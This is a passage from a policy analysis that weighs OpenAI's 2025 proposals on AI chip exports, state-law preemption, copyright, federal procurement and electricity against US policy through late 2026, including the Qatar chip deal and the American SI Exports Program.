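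The Bureau of Industry and Security can investigate shell companies and missing servers, but has no particular expertise in civil liberties. The State Department assesses human rights abroad, but it also has to maintain relations with the governments it assesses, and the White House has trade and military interests to consider. In May 2025, President Trump agreed to an economic partnership with Qatar that the US government valued at $1.2 trillion or more. It's hard to imagine an official risking that partnership by ruling that Qatar's police were misusing a chatbot.

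Enforcement would be difficult even with an honest judge. The United States has the most leverage over a buyer before the chips are delivered. Afterwards it can refuse to sell the next generation, and it can press American companies to withdraw software and support, but chips already in a data centre will keep working. Hardware-enabled mechanisms might eventually let a seller disable chips remotely, but Lehane mentioned them only for Tier II, and as something for industry and government to develop.

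His suggested ban on using data centres for "human rights violators" has the best chance of working, because it would bind the data centre's operator, which can lose its licence, instead of relying on a government's promise. As written, though, the ban covers only military and intelligence missions, so it might not apply to a civilian ministry that used AI to find critics.

### From the diffusion rule to export deals

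In May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American allies and partners. The Bureau promised a replacement and at the same time warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export law.

The administration combined licences, deals with individual governments and a programme to promote American exports, rather than creating a new worldwide system of tiers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the departments of Commerce and State to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, as MeriTalk reported. A full-stack package contains everything a customer needs, from chips and data storage to models, cybersecurity and applications. The plan also called for work on verifying the location of advanced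 chips and for new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines.

An executive order set up the American AI Exports Program to deliver these packages. Commerce launched it that October, but Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as late and "sometimes marred by confusion". Groups of companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The program excluded Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

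On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 packages. It had by then renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because another executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The other benefits are faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A second phase opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and don't offer the full stack.

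It is too early to count sales, but there is already a dispute over whether the programme will cause any. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that it should serve as economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their worry seems justified in at least some cases. The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33 packages, and according to Stan, the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Diplomatic help may win Salesforce a few more customers, but the company hardly needs it to enter foreign markets.

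Deals with individual governments have so far specified how many chips they cover. On 23 November the US government agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run there. The deal includes rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities, and the Bureau will monitor compliance. The announcement includes no condition on how Qatar, a hereditary emirate, may use AI on its own people.

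The diffusion rule could have allowed these quantities. QAI's 100,000 chips are twice the cap for unvetted buyers, but well below the 320,000 that a National Verified End User could buy. The American companies could have applied for universal status. The main change is that governments negotiated Qatar's total, whereas under the diffusion rule a company could apply under published requirements.

### How much did OpenAI get?

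Several parts of OpenAI's proposal now have a counterpart in American policy.

| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | US policy, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| End country caps | No general caps, though a deal like Qatar's sets a ceiling for one country |
| Stricter treatment for countries with a record of diversion | Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of diversion risk |
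| Light controls on model weights, or none | The control on weights is repealed |
| Keep an existing licence exception for manufacturing by trusted partners | Kept |
| Global bans on Huawei's chips | A warning to users of Ascend chips, and no Chinese technology in the export packages |
| Keep or widen controls on China | Looser for H200-class chips, tighter for rented compute |
| A commitment to democratic AI principles | No counterpart in the Qatar announcement or the November 2026 licensing rule |

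The closest match to Lehane's proposal is the treatment of diversion. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on rented compute, singles out five countries for a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is similar to Lehane's Tier II, except that he considered a country's past record rather than its present risk. The rule's exemption for American buyers resembles his idea that companies from trusted countries should keep control of the data centres.

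The Bureau went further than OpenAI on enforcement. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Lehane had proposed help and incentives for such countries but no penalties beyond stricter controls.

None of this shows that OpenAI caused the changes. American allies and much of the industry had also objected to the caps, and the goal of getting the world to build on American technology came from the administration that wrote the diffusion rule. The Trump administration also abandoned the tiers that OpenAI had asked it to keep, and it left out the democratic commitment, the most distinctive part of OpenAI's proposal. The Commerce Department uses similar language to promote the export programme. The International Trade Administration quotes William Kimmitt, the department's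 under secretary for international trade, as wanting the world's AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". But a package can reflect American values in that sense without requiring any commitment from the buyer.

### Should the United States spread its chips widely?

Supporters of wide sales argue that countries will build AI infrastructure whether or not Washington approves. Lehane wrote that investors around the world had hundreds of billions of dollars ready for it, and that the money would go to China-backed projects if the United States moved slowly. Supporters also argue that capping chip sales to a friendly country would give Huawei a customer for years, because customers rarely switch suppliers.

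The argument is sound, but it assumes that Huawei has chips to sell. Chinese companies' large requests for American chips suggest that Chinese suppliers were not meeting demand even at home. A country that Washington turned away in 2025 or 2026 would have struggled to get a comparable number of chips from China. That will change if Chinese production grows, and data centres last for many years, so the argument supports preparing for that growth more than it supports selling to every country immediately.

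Selling chips to a country also doesn't guarantee that it will use American AI on them, since Nvidia's hardware can run Chinese open-weight models too. The export packages partly address this by bundling models with the chips, although a customer can add other models later.

The diplomatic case against the caps seems stronger to me than the commercial one, so to speak, in Europe above all.

The diffusion rule put Germany in Tier I and Poland in Tier II, although both belong to NATO and the European Union. This offended the Polish government, whose help Washington needs in controlling exports, and had little security benefit.

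The main argument against OpenAI's plan is the risk of smuggling. Selling more chips to more countries creates more places from which they can be smuggled, and a country gets a record of diversion only after some chips have already gone. Smugglers can then move to a country with a clean record, where OpenAI's plan would set no cap to limit the damage. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going on to China. If a tenth of them did, China would have received more than $1 billion worth of hardware through one customer.

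A cap is crude because it restricts honest buyers as much as smugglers, but it limits how many chips a country can lose to smuggling before anyone notices. Inspections, customer checks and location verification are better targeted, and OpenAI supported measures of this kind. But they require inspectors and working technology, and a government can lift a cap much faster than it can put these in place.

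Selling chips widely also reduces Washington's leverage. The diffusion rule offered governments a larger chip allowance in return for tightening customs checks or signing an agreement with Washington, and a country with unlimited access has less reason to do either. Supporters of wide sales can answer that dependence also gives Washington leverage, since a country with American data centres will want American replacement chips in a few years. That works only if no other supplier has caught up by then, and only if Washington is willing to cut off a customer in which American companies have invested billions.

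Moving the most powerful computers abroad also creates a risk that the host government will seize or spy on them. This was partly why the Biden administration wanted to keep frontier training in the United States. Lehane's security requirements address theft by outsiders and Chinese influence, but not seizure or spying by the host government.

These objections are much weaker for Poland than for a country with weak customs enforcement or an unaccountable government. The diffusion rule could distinguish such cases by verifying individual buyers, which let a well-secured company buy in bulk even if its country as a whole was a risk. OpenAI kept something similar for Tier II countries, but would have let Tier I countries buy without limit if they made a commitment that OpenAI never defined.

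## Which domestic policies did OpenAI justify by competition with China?

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI used competition with China to argue for three changes inside the United States. Lehane wanted Congress to override some state AI laws, AI companies to stay free to train on copyrighted work without permission, and federal agencies to approve and buy AI faster. (His requests on energy and taxes rest mostly on a separate argument about electricity.)

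Each time, he argued that a rule holds back American companies while Chinese ones escape it or move faster. This is partly true, but it justifies much less than he asked for. OpenAI got most of what it wanted on purchasing, but Congress has passed no law on the other two requests. By September 2026, Lehane himself was endorsing state AI laws.

### State AI laws

Lehane's case for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, runs roughly as follows:

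1. American states are writing their own AI laws, some of them modelled on the European Union's.
2. States can enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
3. Compliance is a heavy burden, and the laws may also leave developers with less and worse training data.
4. The laws therefore help China, and the federal government should shield American companies from them.

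Lehane called this advantage "regulatory arbitrage". Under his plan, companies that chose to work with a federal testing body would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security".

To show the size of the problem, Lehane cited 781 AI bills in state legislatures. Most bills never become law. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had counted 741 a week earlier, and many of them overlapped, according to Fortune (2025). Texas and California, for example, each had a bill on discrimination by AI. The count also doesn't match the request, since few of these bills concerned the security of frontier models. The only bill on that subject that Lehane named was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months before.

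State laws treat American and Chinese companies alike, so a Chinese company that sells a chatbot in California has to follow the same statute as OpenAI. But Lehane is right that enforcement differs. California can collect a fine from OpenAI, which has its headquarters there, whereas a company in Hangzhou with no American staff or bank account might ignore a subpoena. The state could still pressure the American app stores and cloud companies that carry the Chinese product, but it has nobody to pressure when a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

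The difference is smaller when a law regulates the businesses that use AI than when it regulates developers. A Colorado employer has to obey the state's law on AI in hiring whether its model is American or Chinese. For laws that regulate developers, the difference also depends on which developers the law covers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chinese and American developers that use less compute are exempt, even if they sell in California.

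Lehane's argument works best for sales outside the United States. California can regulate how OpenAI tests a model that it will sell in Brazil, but it has no power over a Chinese developer that sells in Brazil and never in California. A federal safety law would burden OpenAI in the same way, so the argument supports light regulation by any American government and gives no reason to prefer federal rules to California's. Chinese developers also face regulation at home, where public chatbots have had to pass security assessments and follow censorship rules since 2023. Lehane gave no estimate of what state laws cost and no example of a model that one had delayed.

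OpenAI has a better argument for preemption that doesn't depend on China. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Fifty different sets of rules are also hardest on small companies, which can't afford the lawyers needed to comply with them all. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, raised this concern and also described preemption as a matter of national security and economic dominance.

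Critics reply that the states acted because Congress had not. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, argued that if OpenAI really wanted a coherent national system, it should lobby for a federal law with the main features of SB 53: published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. This was a strong objection to the March 2025 plan, because Lehane's federal programme was voluntary and, as Fortune noted, would not set rules. Preempting state rules would have left the largest developers with almost no binding rules on frontier security.

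### Copyrighted training data

Fair use is the part of American copyright law that lets people use protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies rely on fair use because they train models on enormous numbers of books, articles and web pages and have permission to use only a small share of them.

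Lehane argued that Chinese developers will train on everything regardless of copyright, and that more data makes better models. If American companies lose fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." He added that strict American rules would do little for writers and artists, because Chinese companies would keep copying their work.

Chinese developers plausibly pay little attention to American copyright, but OpenAI's argument is weaker in assuming that losing fair use means losing the data. A company without fair use can still buy a licence, and OpenAI already had agreements with the Associated Press and News Corp, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Invokes Chinese Competition in Call for Lighter AI Regulations*. Losing fair use would make data more expensive and put some of it out of reach, because no company can negotiate with everyone who has written a web page. Congress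 could reduce that problem with a compulsory licence, which lets users pay a set fee instead of asking permission, as it did long ago for musicians who record other people's songs. American companies could also do some training in Japan, whose copyright law is much more permissive.

Developers also need more than data. An American company with less text but far more compute than its Chinese rivals might well stay ahead, and Lehane himself assumes in his requests on chips that compute matters a great deal. Losing fair use could narrow the American lead, perhaps seriously, but "effectively over" is an exaggeration.

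His claim about writers and artists is even weaker. Under a strict rule, they would gain little from DeepSeek but could gain a lot from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

How much AI companies should pay authors is harder to say. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive quoted in CPO Magazine, thinks that paying every author fairly would probably make AI companies permanently unprofitable. OpenAI could cite that in favour of a copyright exemption, but Kolochenko argues that an exemption would take from authors the value of their work, and asks why other modern technologies shouldn't then get exemptions too. Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, responds directly to the China argument in Publishers Weekly's *News Corp Chief Robert Thomson Stands Up for Copyright* (2025), saying that America's advantage over China is its ingenuity and creativity. On that view, letting AI companies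 take creative work for free would weaken that advantage. Thomson's company sells licences to AI developers, so he, like OpenAI, has a financial interest in the outcome.

Lehane's requests were more modest than his rhetoric. He wanted the government to weigh in on lawsuits where it saw a threat to innovation, oppose foreign copyright rules such as the European Union's opt-out for rights holders, check whether American companies had enough data, and release more of its own data. He didn't ask Congress for a new copyright exemption.

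President Trump took up the argument when he launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) reports that he called paying for every article or book "not doable" and said "China's not doing it". The plan itself doesn't mention copyright, so the headline overstates what happened. In December Trump signed an executive order that listed respect for copyright among the aims of a national AI law. The following March the White House favoured leaving the copyright question to the courts and told Congress not to interfere, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

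The courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but warned that such training would often be illegal. He also rejected the idea that losing in court would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the books were as valuable as the companies said, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

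In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company that had trained a rival to Westlaw on Westlaw's case summaries. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide the combined lawsuits that authors and news publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those lawsuits were still pending in November.

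Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion and remains one of the leading developers, which suggests that a company can pay copyright holders and still compete. But the settlement covered only past copying of a limited set of books. A duty to license most of the text on the internet would cost far more, and a start-up couldn't have paid even the $1.5 billion.

### Federal purchasing and security approval

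The third argument is about the government's own use of AI. Lehane wrote that China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military, while American agencies use very little. He blamed slow approval. To sell cloud software to the government, a company usually has to go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the software's security. He wrote that this process takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers, "with no clear evidence of additional protection for government data".

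Lehane proposed faster approval for AI tools that met certain criteria, and possibly a temporary waiver so that agencies could try products before full approval. Companies would still have to accept continuous monitoring. Agencies could then start using new services about a year earlier. He also wanted quicker clearances for AI companies to do secret work, and government money for custom models trained on classified data.

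Slow approval of AI for government use plausibly affects the contest with China in defence and intelligence. If Chinese analysts can search satellite images with a current model and American analysts have to wait 18 months for one, the Americans are at a disadvantage. The argument is much weaker for most civilian agencies. ChatGPT may help a clerk answer questions about pensions, and taxpayers may benefit too, but that work isn't part of the contest with China. Slow approval doesn't help Chinese companies win the business either, since they have almost no chance of selling AI to the US government.

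Competition with China is also a reason to check new AI services carefully. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud and read the email of officials at the State and Commerce departments. An agency that puts real data into a new AI service before full approval gives hackers another place to steal it from. But Microsoft's cloud already had federal approval, which lends some support to Lehane's doubts about how much protection the long process provides.

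Some of his criteria for the faster route concerned security, such as a recent test by outside experts who try to break in. Others did not, including one that the company have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised evaluation. His example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A high score is not evidence that a service protects government data, but this criterion would have favoured OpenAI over smaller software companies that build on other firms' models.

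The administration moved quickly to bring AI into federal agencies. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, agreed with OpenAI that each agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. The same month, FedRAMP began prioritizing AI services in a new, faster approval process, and GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try several companies' models for free.

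### The Action Plan and state law

The domestic part of the July 2025 plan matched OpenAI's requests most closely on government use of AI. In the plan, which AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration tells agencies to give language models, as far as practicable, to every employee whose work could benefit. It also tells GSA to set up a "toolbox" from which any agency can choose among models. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) identifies rapid purchasing as a main element of the strategy. The administration also said the government should buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias", a condition Lehane had not asked for.

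The plan was more cautious than OpenAI on state law. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and to limit it where those rules might make it less effective. But it promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan came three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

| Request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Early December 2026 |
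| --- | --- | --- |
| Preempt state rules on frontier model security | Less federal money for states with burdensome rules | No federal statute, and the California, New York and Illinois laws stand |
| Protect fair use for AI training | No mention | Courts are deciding case by case |
| Open up more government data | New scientific datasets and secure access to federal data | The White House has asked Congress to make federal data easier to use |
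| Speed up security approval | No mention of FedRAMP | AI services get priority in a faster process |
| Make it easier for agencies to buy AI | A purchasing toolbox and access for staff | USAi and low-priced deals |

President Trump went further in December 2025 with the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that excessive state regulation stood in the way. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also objected that laws like Colorado's forced "ideological bias" into models, a complaint that has little to do with China.

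Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in January, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In March the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. According to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the proposal would stop states from regulating AI development, the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it, and developers' liability when other people misuse their models. CSET also notes that the framework contains little about frontier risks. The proposed preemption goes well beyond what Lehane had requested, which covered only frontier security and came with a federal testing programme.

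The Federal Trade Commission followed in July with a draft statement saying that federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has opposed these moves, arguing that a president can't eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). OpenAI had accepted much the same point in a footnote to its submission, where Lehane wrote that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

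The pressure may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original act from the time he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

Congress is now moving in the other direction. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption",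 which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The question passes in January to a Democratic-majority House, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### OpenAI's change of position on state law

While the administration was attacking state laws, OpenAI began to support some of them. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* called this a "backup strategy". With Congress deadlocked, Lehane was trying to get a "critical mass" of states to pass similar safety laws that the industry could accept. He called this approach "reverse federalism".

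In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI made reverse federalism its official policy. It proposed that Congress base a federal law on the common elements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, add testing by CAISI, and then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. The company had dropped its request for broad protection from liability and now opposed "blanket safe harbors". It also wanted federal agencies to ban frontier AI that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, although in 2025 it had wanted them to try new tools sooner.

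OpenAI still wanted a single national standard. In July, Lehane (2026) praised the three states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* but warned of "policy creep" and a "patchwork" that would slow the spread of democratic AI. He also wanted states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Trump's June order had put the National Security Agency in charge of assessing the risks, but OpenAI preferred CAISI. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Altman endorsed the order anyway.

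In September Lehane went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and said that until then states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors;
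- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots;
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make biological attacks harder.

Newsom signed two of the bills that week, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

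Critics see this as self-interested. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes OpenAI as trying to make the patchwork of state laws as favourable to itself as it can. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Both are probably partly right, but the laws have some substance. The Illinois law requires outside audits, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company had backed it.

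OpenAI can reconcile some of this with what it said in 2025. It was then complaining partly about conflicting laws, and the three state laws are similar. SB 53 is also milder than SB 1047. And if models have become more dangerous, a rule that was not worth having in March 2025 may be worth having now.

None of this supports Lehane's earlier claim that state laws help Chinese developers because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. That reasoning applies equally to three matching laws, three conflicting ones, and the California bills he endorsed in September. If anything, the enforcement problem had grown, because he now expected open models from around the world to approach the frontier and spread widely. Yet he didn't mention any advantage to China. He argued instead that strong safeguards would help the United States lead, since people and governments won't adopt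 technology they don't trust.

So either the advantage to China was always small, or OpenAI now thinks that safety matters more than that advantage. In both cases, showing that a law binds American companies more tightly than Chinese ones is not enough to justify preempting it. OpenAI would also have to show how large the disadvantage is and compare it with what the law achieves, which it did not do in 2025.

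## Why does OpenAI say that electricity will decide the contest with China?

OpenAI argues that AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, that China is adding power plants much faster than the United States, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI if it doesn't catch up on power. Its figures for the two countries are about right. But only a small part of China's new electricity goes to AI, and chips are scarcer in China than power. A power shortage is a bigger problem for the United States, which has the chips. OpenAI used the argument to ask for faster permits and for public money, including a tax credit that could be worth tens of billions of dollars to its own data centres.

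### The "electron gap"

On 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He said that China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at one moment, and a large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt. Lehane called the difference between the two countries an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

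He blamed slow approvals and scarce equipment. One transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete, and buyers often wait more than two years for critical grid equipment. A month earlier, OpenAI had tied the problem to its theme of democracy in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). The company wrote that China's leaders can order power plants to be built, and that democracies have to prove they can build just as fast.

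### Are the figures right?

Chinese official data support the 429 GW figure. Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024* reports that China's total capacity grew by 14.6 per cent to 3,348 GW, an increase of about 427 GW. The American figure is also plausible. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) that the country added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, so the 2024 total must have been a little lower.

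Lehane made one mistake, though it doesn't undermine his main point. He wrote that China accounted for more than half of "global electricity growth" and that the United States contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". If 51 GW were 12 per cent of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 GW, which is less than China added alone. He seems to have taken the shares from International Energy Agency (IEA) data on electricity use, which he confused with capacity.

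The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) reports that China added 543 GW in 2025. That was about ten times as much as the United States added, up from eight times in 2024.

| Added in 2025 | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | Under 6 GW |
| Batteries | Not in the total | 15 GW |
| Other, mainly coal and gas | 109 GW | About 5 GW |
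| Total | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Rough average output | 120 GW | 11 GW |

Solar and wind made up 83 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that they accounted for 47.3 per cent of the country's total capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 per cent of its electricity that year. Given China's total consumption, solar and wind farms produced on average about 16 per cent of what they would have if they had run at full power all year, compared with about 46 per cent for other plants. At those rates, the 543 GW added in 2025 would produce about 120 GW on average.

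This objection to Lehane's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the United States is also building mostly solar. American solar farms run closer to full power than Chinese ones, averaging roughly a quarter of it, but more than a quarter of new American capacity is batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. After adjusting for both, China is still adding about eleven times as much as the United States.

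A better objection is that China may not need everything it builds. Its plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局* (2026). That is about a third of the time. China is also adding capacity more slowly, with roughly 410 GW added in the year to October 2026, compared with about 550 GW the year before.

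Comparing growth in electricity use avoids the problem of idle plants. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that China will use about 2,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) more in 2030 than in 2025, and the United States about 420 TWh more. (A terawatt-hour is what a 1 GW plant produces in 1,000 hours at full power.) China's expected increase is still about six times that of the United States.

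### How much of this power goes to AI?

Most of China's new electricity will go to factories, air conditioning, electric cars and other uses. Estimates of computing's share vary widely. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts data centres at 1.2 per cent of Chinese demand in 2025 and 2.3 per cent in 2030. Dialogue Earth relays a projection from Chinese media that computing's share will rise from 1.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. These forecasts imply that computing will take 170 to 500 TWh of the extra 2,600 TWh, or 6 to 19 per cent, so at least four fifths of the growth would have little to do with AI.

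The IEA expects data centres to account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand, adding 210 TWh over five years. Each year's increase would need a little under 5 GW of constant power, more than two fifths of the roughly 11 GW that the plants and batteries added in 2025 supply on average. Total growth in demand would need nearly 10 GW a year, which leaves very little to replace old plants that close, so Lehane is right that about 50 GW a year is not comfortable.

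His target of 100 GW is harder to justify from these forecasts. With the mix of solar, batteries and wind that American developers planned for 2026, 100 GW of new capacity would supply about 20 GW on average, or twice the growth that the IEA expects. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that about 30 GW would run all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold worldwide as of 2025. The target makes sense if AI grows much faster than the IEA expects. OpenAI thinks it will, and may be right.

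The United States could get fairly close to the target without a national programme. Developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, but they usually build less than they plan. Halfway through 2025, they expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), but they added 53 GW. The same percentage shortfall would mean about 71 GW in 2026.

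National totals also don't show how soon a particular site can get power, which is what data centre developers complain about most. Texas was due to get 40 per cent of the new solar capacity in 2026 and more than half of the batteries, but its grid has few connections to the rest of the country. The additions therefore help OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but do almost nothing for a data centre in Virginia. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is also concerned with how quickly a large data centre can connect to the grid and how reliably it can run.

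Some American developers are building their own gas plants to avoid the wait. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that these developers need 30 to 70 per cent more generating equipment than their demand alone requires, because they have no other backup supply. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. So the parts of Lehane's letter about grid connections and equipment address a real constraint, probably better than the 100 GW target does.

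### Why chips may limit China more

China has the opposite problem. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune that power isn't even a question for AI developers there.

Chinese companies sought about 3.4 million American chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and running them all would take little of China's electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment. If all 3.4 million chips were H200s, they would need about 6 GW. That is 1 per cent of the generating capacity China added in 2025, or 5 per cent of the average output of that new capacity. More solar power would not have helped the companies get the chips, most of which never arrived.

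China has difficulty making the chips itself because the United States and its allies control exports of chipmaking machines. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is also in short supply worldwide, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Plentiful electricity does help China somewhat. A company with cheap power can afford to run less efficient chips, which makes up for some of the weakness of Chinese hardware. But cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips. If China's chip production grows quickly, its data centres will probably get power faster than American ones, and Lehane's argument will become much stronger.

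For now, the strongest version of OpenAI's case is that the United States could waste some of its lead in chips if some of them sit unused for lack of a grid connection. Elon Musk made this point at Davos in January 2026, when he predicted that companies would soon produce more chips than they could turn on, "except for China", according to Asia Times.

### What OpenAI asked the government to provide

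In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI had already asked for help with capital, permits and equipment. The requests became more specific in September and October.

| Request | Date | Who would benefit directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government commitments to buy compute, and guarantees | March 2025 | Companies building AI data centres |
| Tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure | March 2025 | Companies building AI data centres |
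| "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and exemptions from environmental review | March 2025 | Data centre and power plant developers |
| Priority for turbines, transformers and switchgear under the Defense Production Act | March and September 2025 | Data centre developers |
| Loan guarantees for buying American-made chips | September 2025 | AI companies, and the chip factories that supply them |
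| A wider tax credit for chip factories, also covering AI servers, grid parts and data centres | October 2025 | Manufacturers and data centre owners |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees | October 2025 | Manufacturers |
| A national reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and other materials | October 2025 | Producers and users of the materials |

The Defense Production Act lets the government move an order to the front of a manufacturer's queue. This gets equipment to a data centre sooner but delays a hospital or town waiting for the same transformer. In October Lehane also proposed connecting data centres to the grid faster if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. This would cost taxpayers little and use capacity that would otherwise stand idle.

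The tax credit was potentially the request most valuable to OpenAI itself. Congress had created it in 2022 to bring chip factories to the United States, and in July 2025 raised it to 35 per cent of the investment. In the same letter, Lehane wrote that Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, would involve more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion to OpenAI and its partners. The amount would depend on what Congress chose to cover, but even a small part of $140 billion would be a large subsidy.

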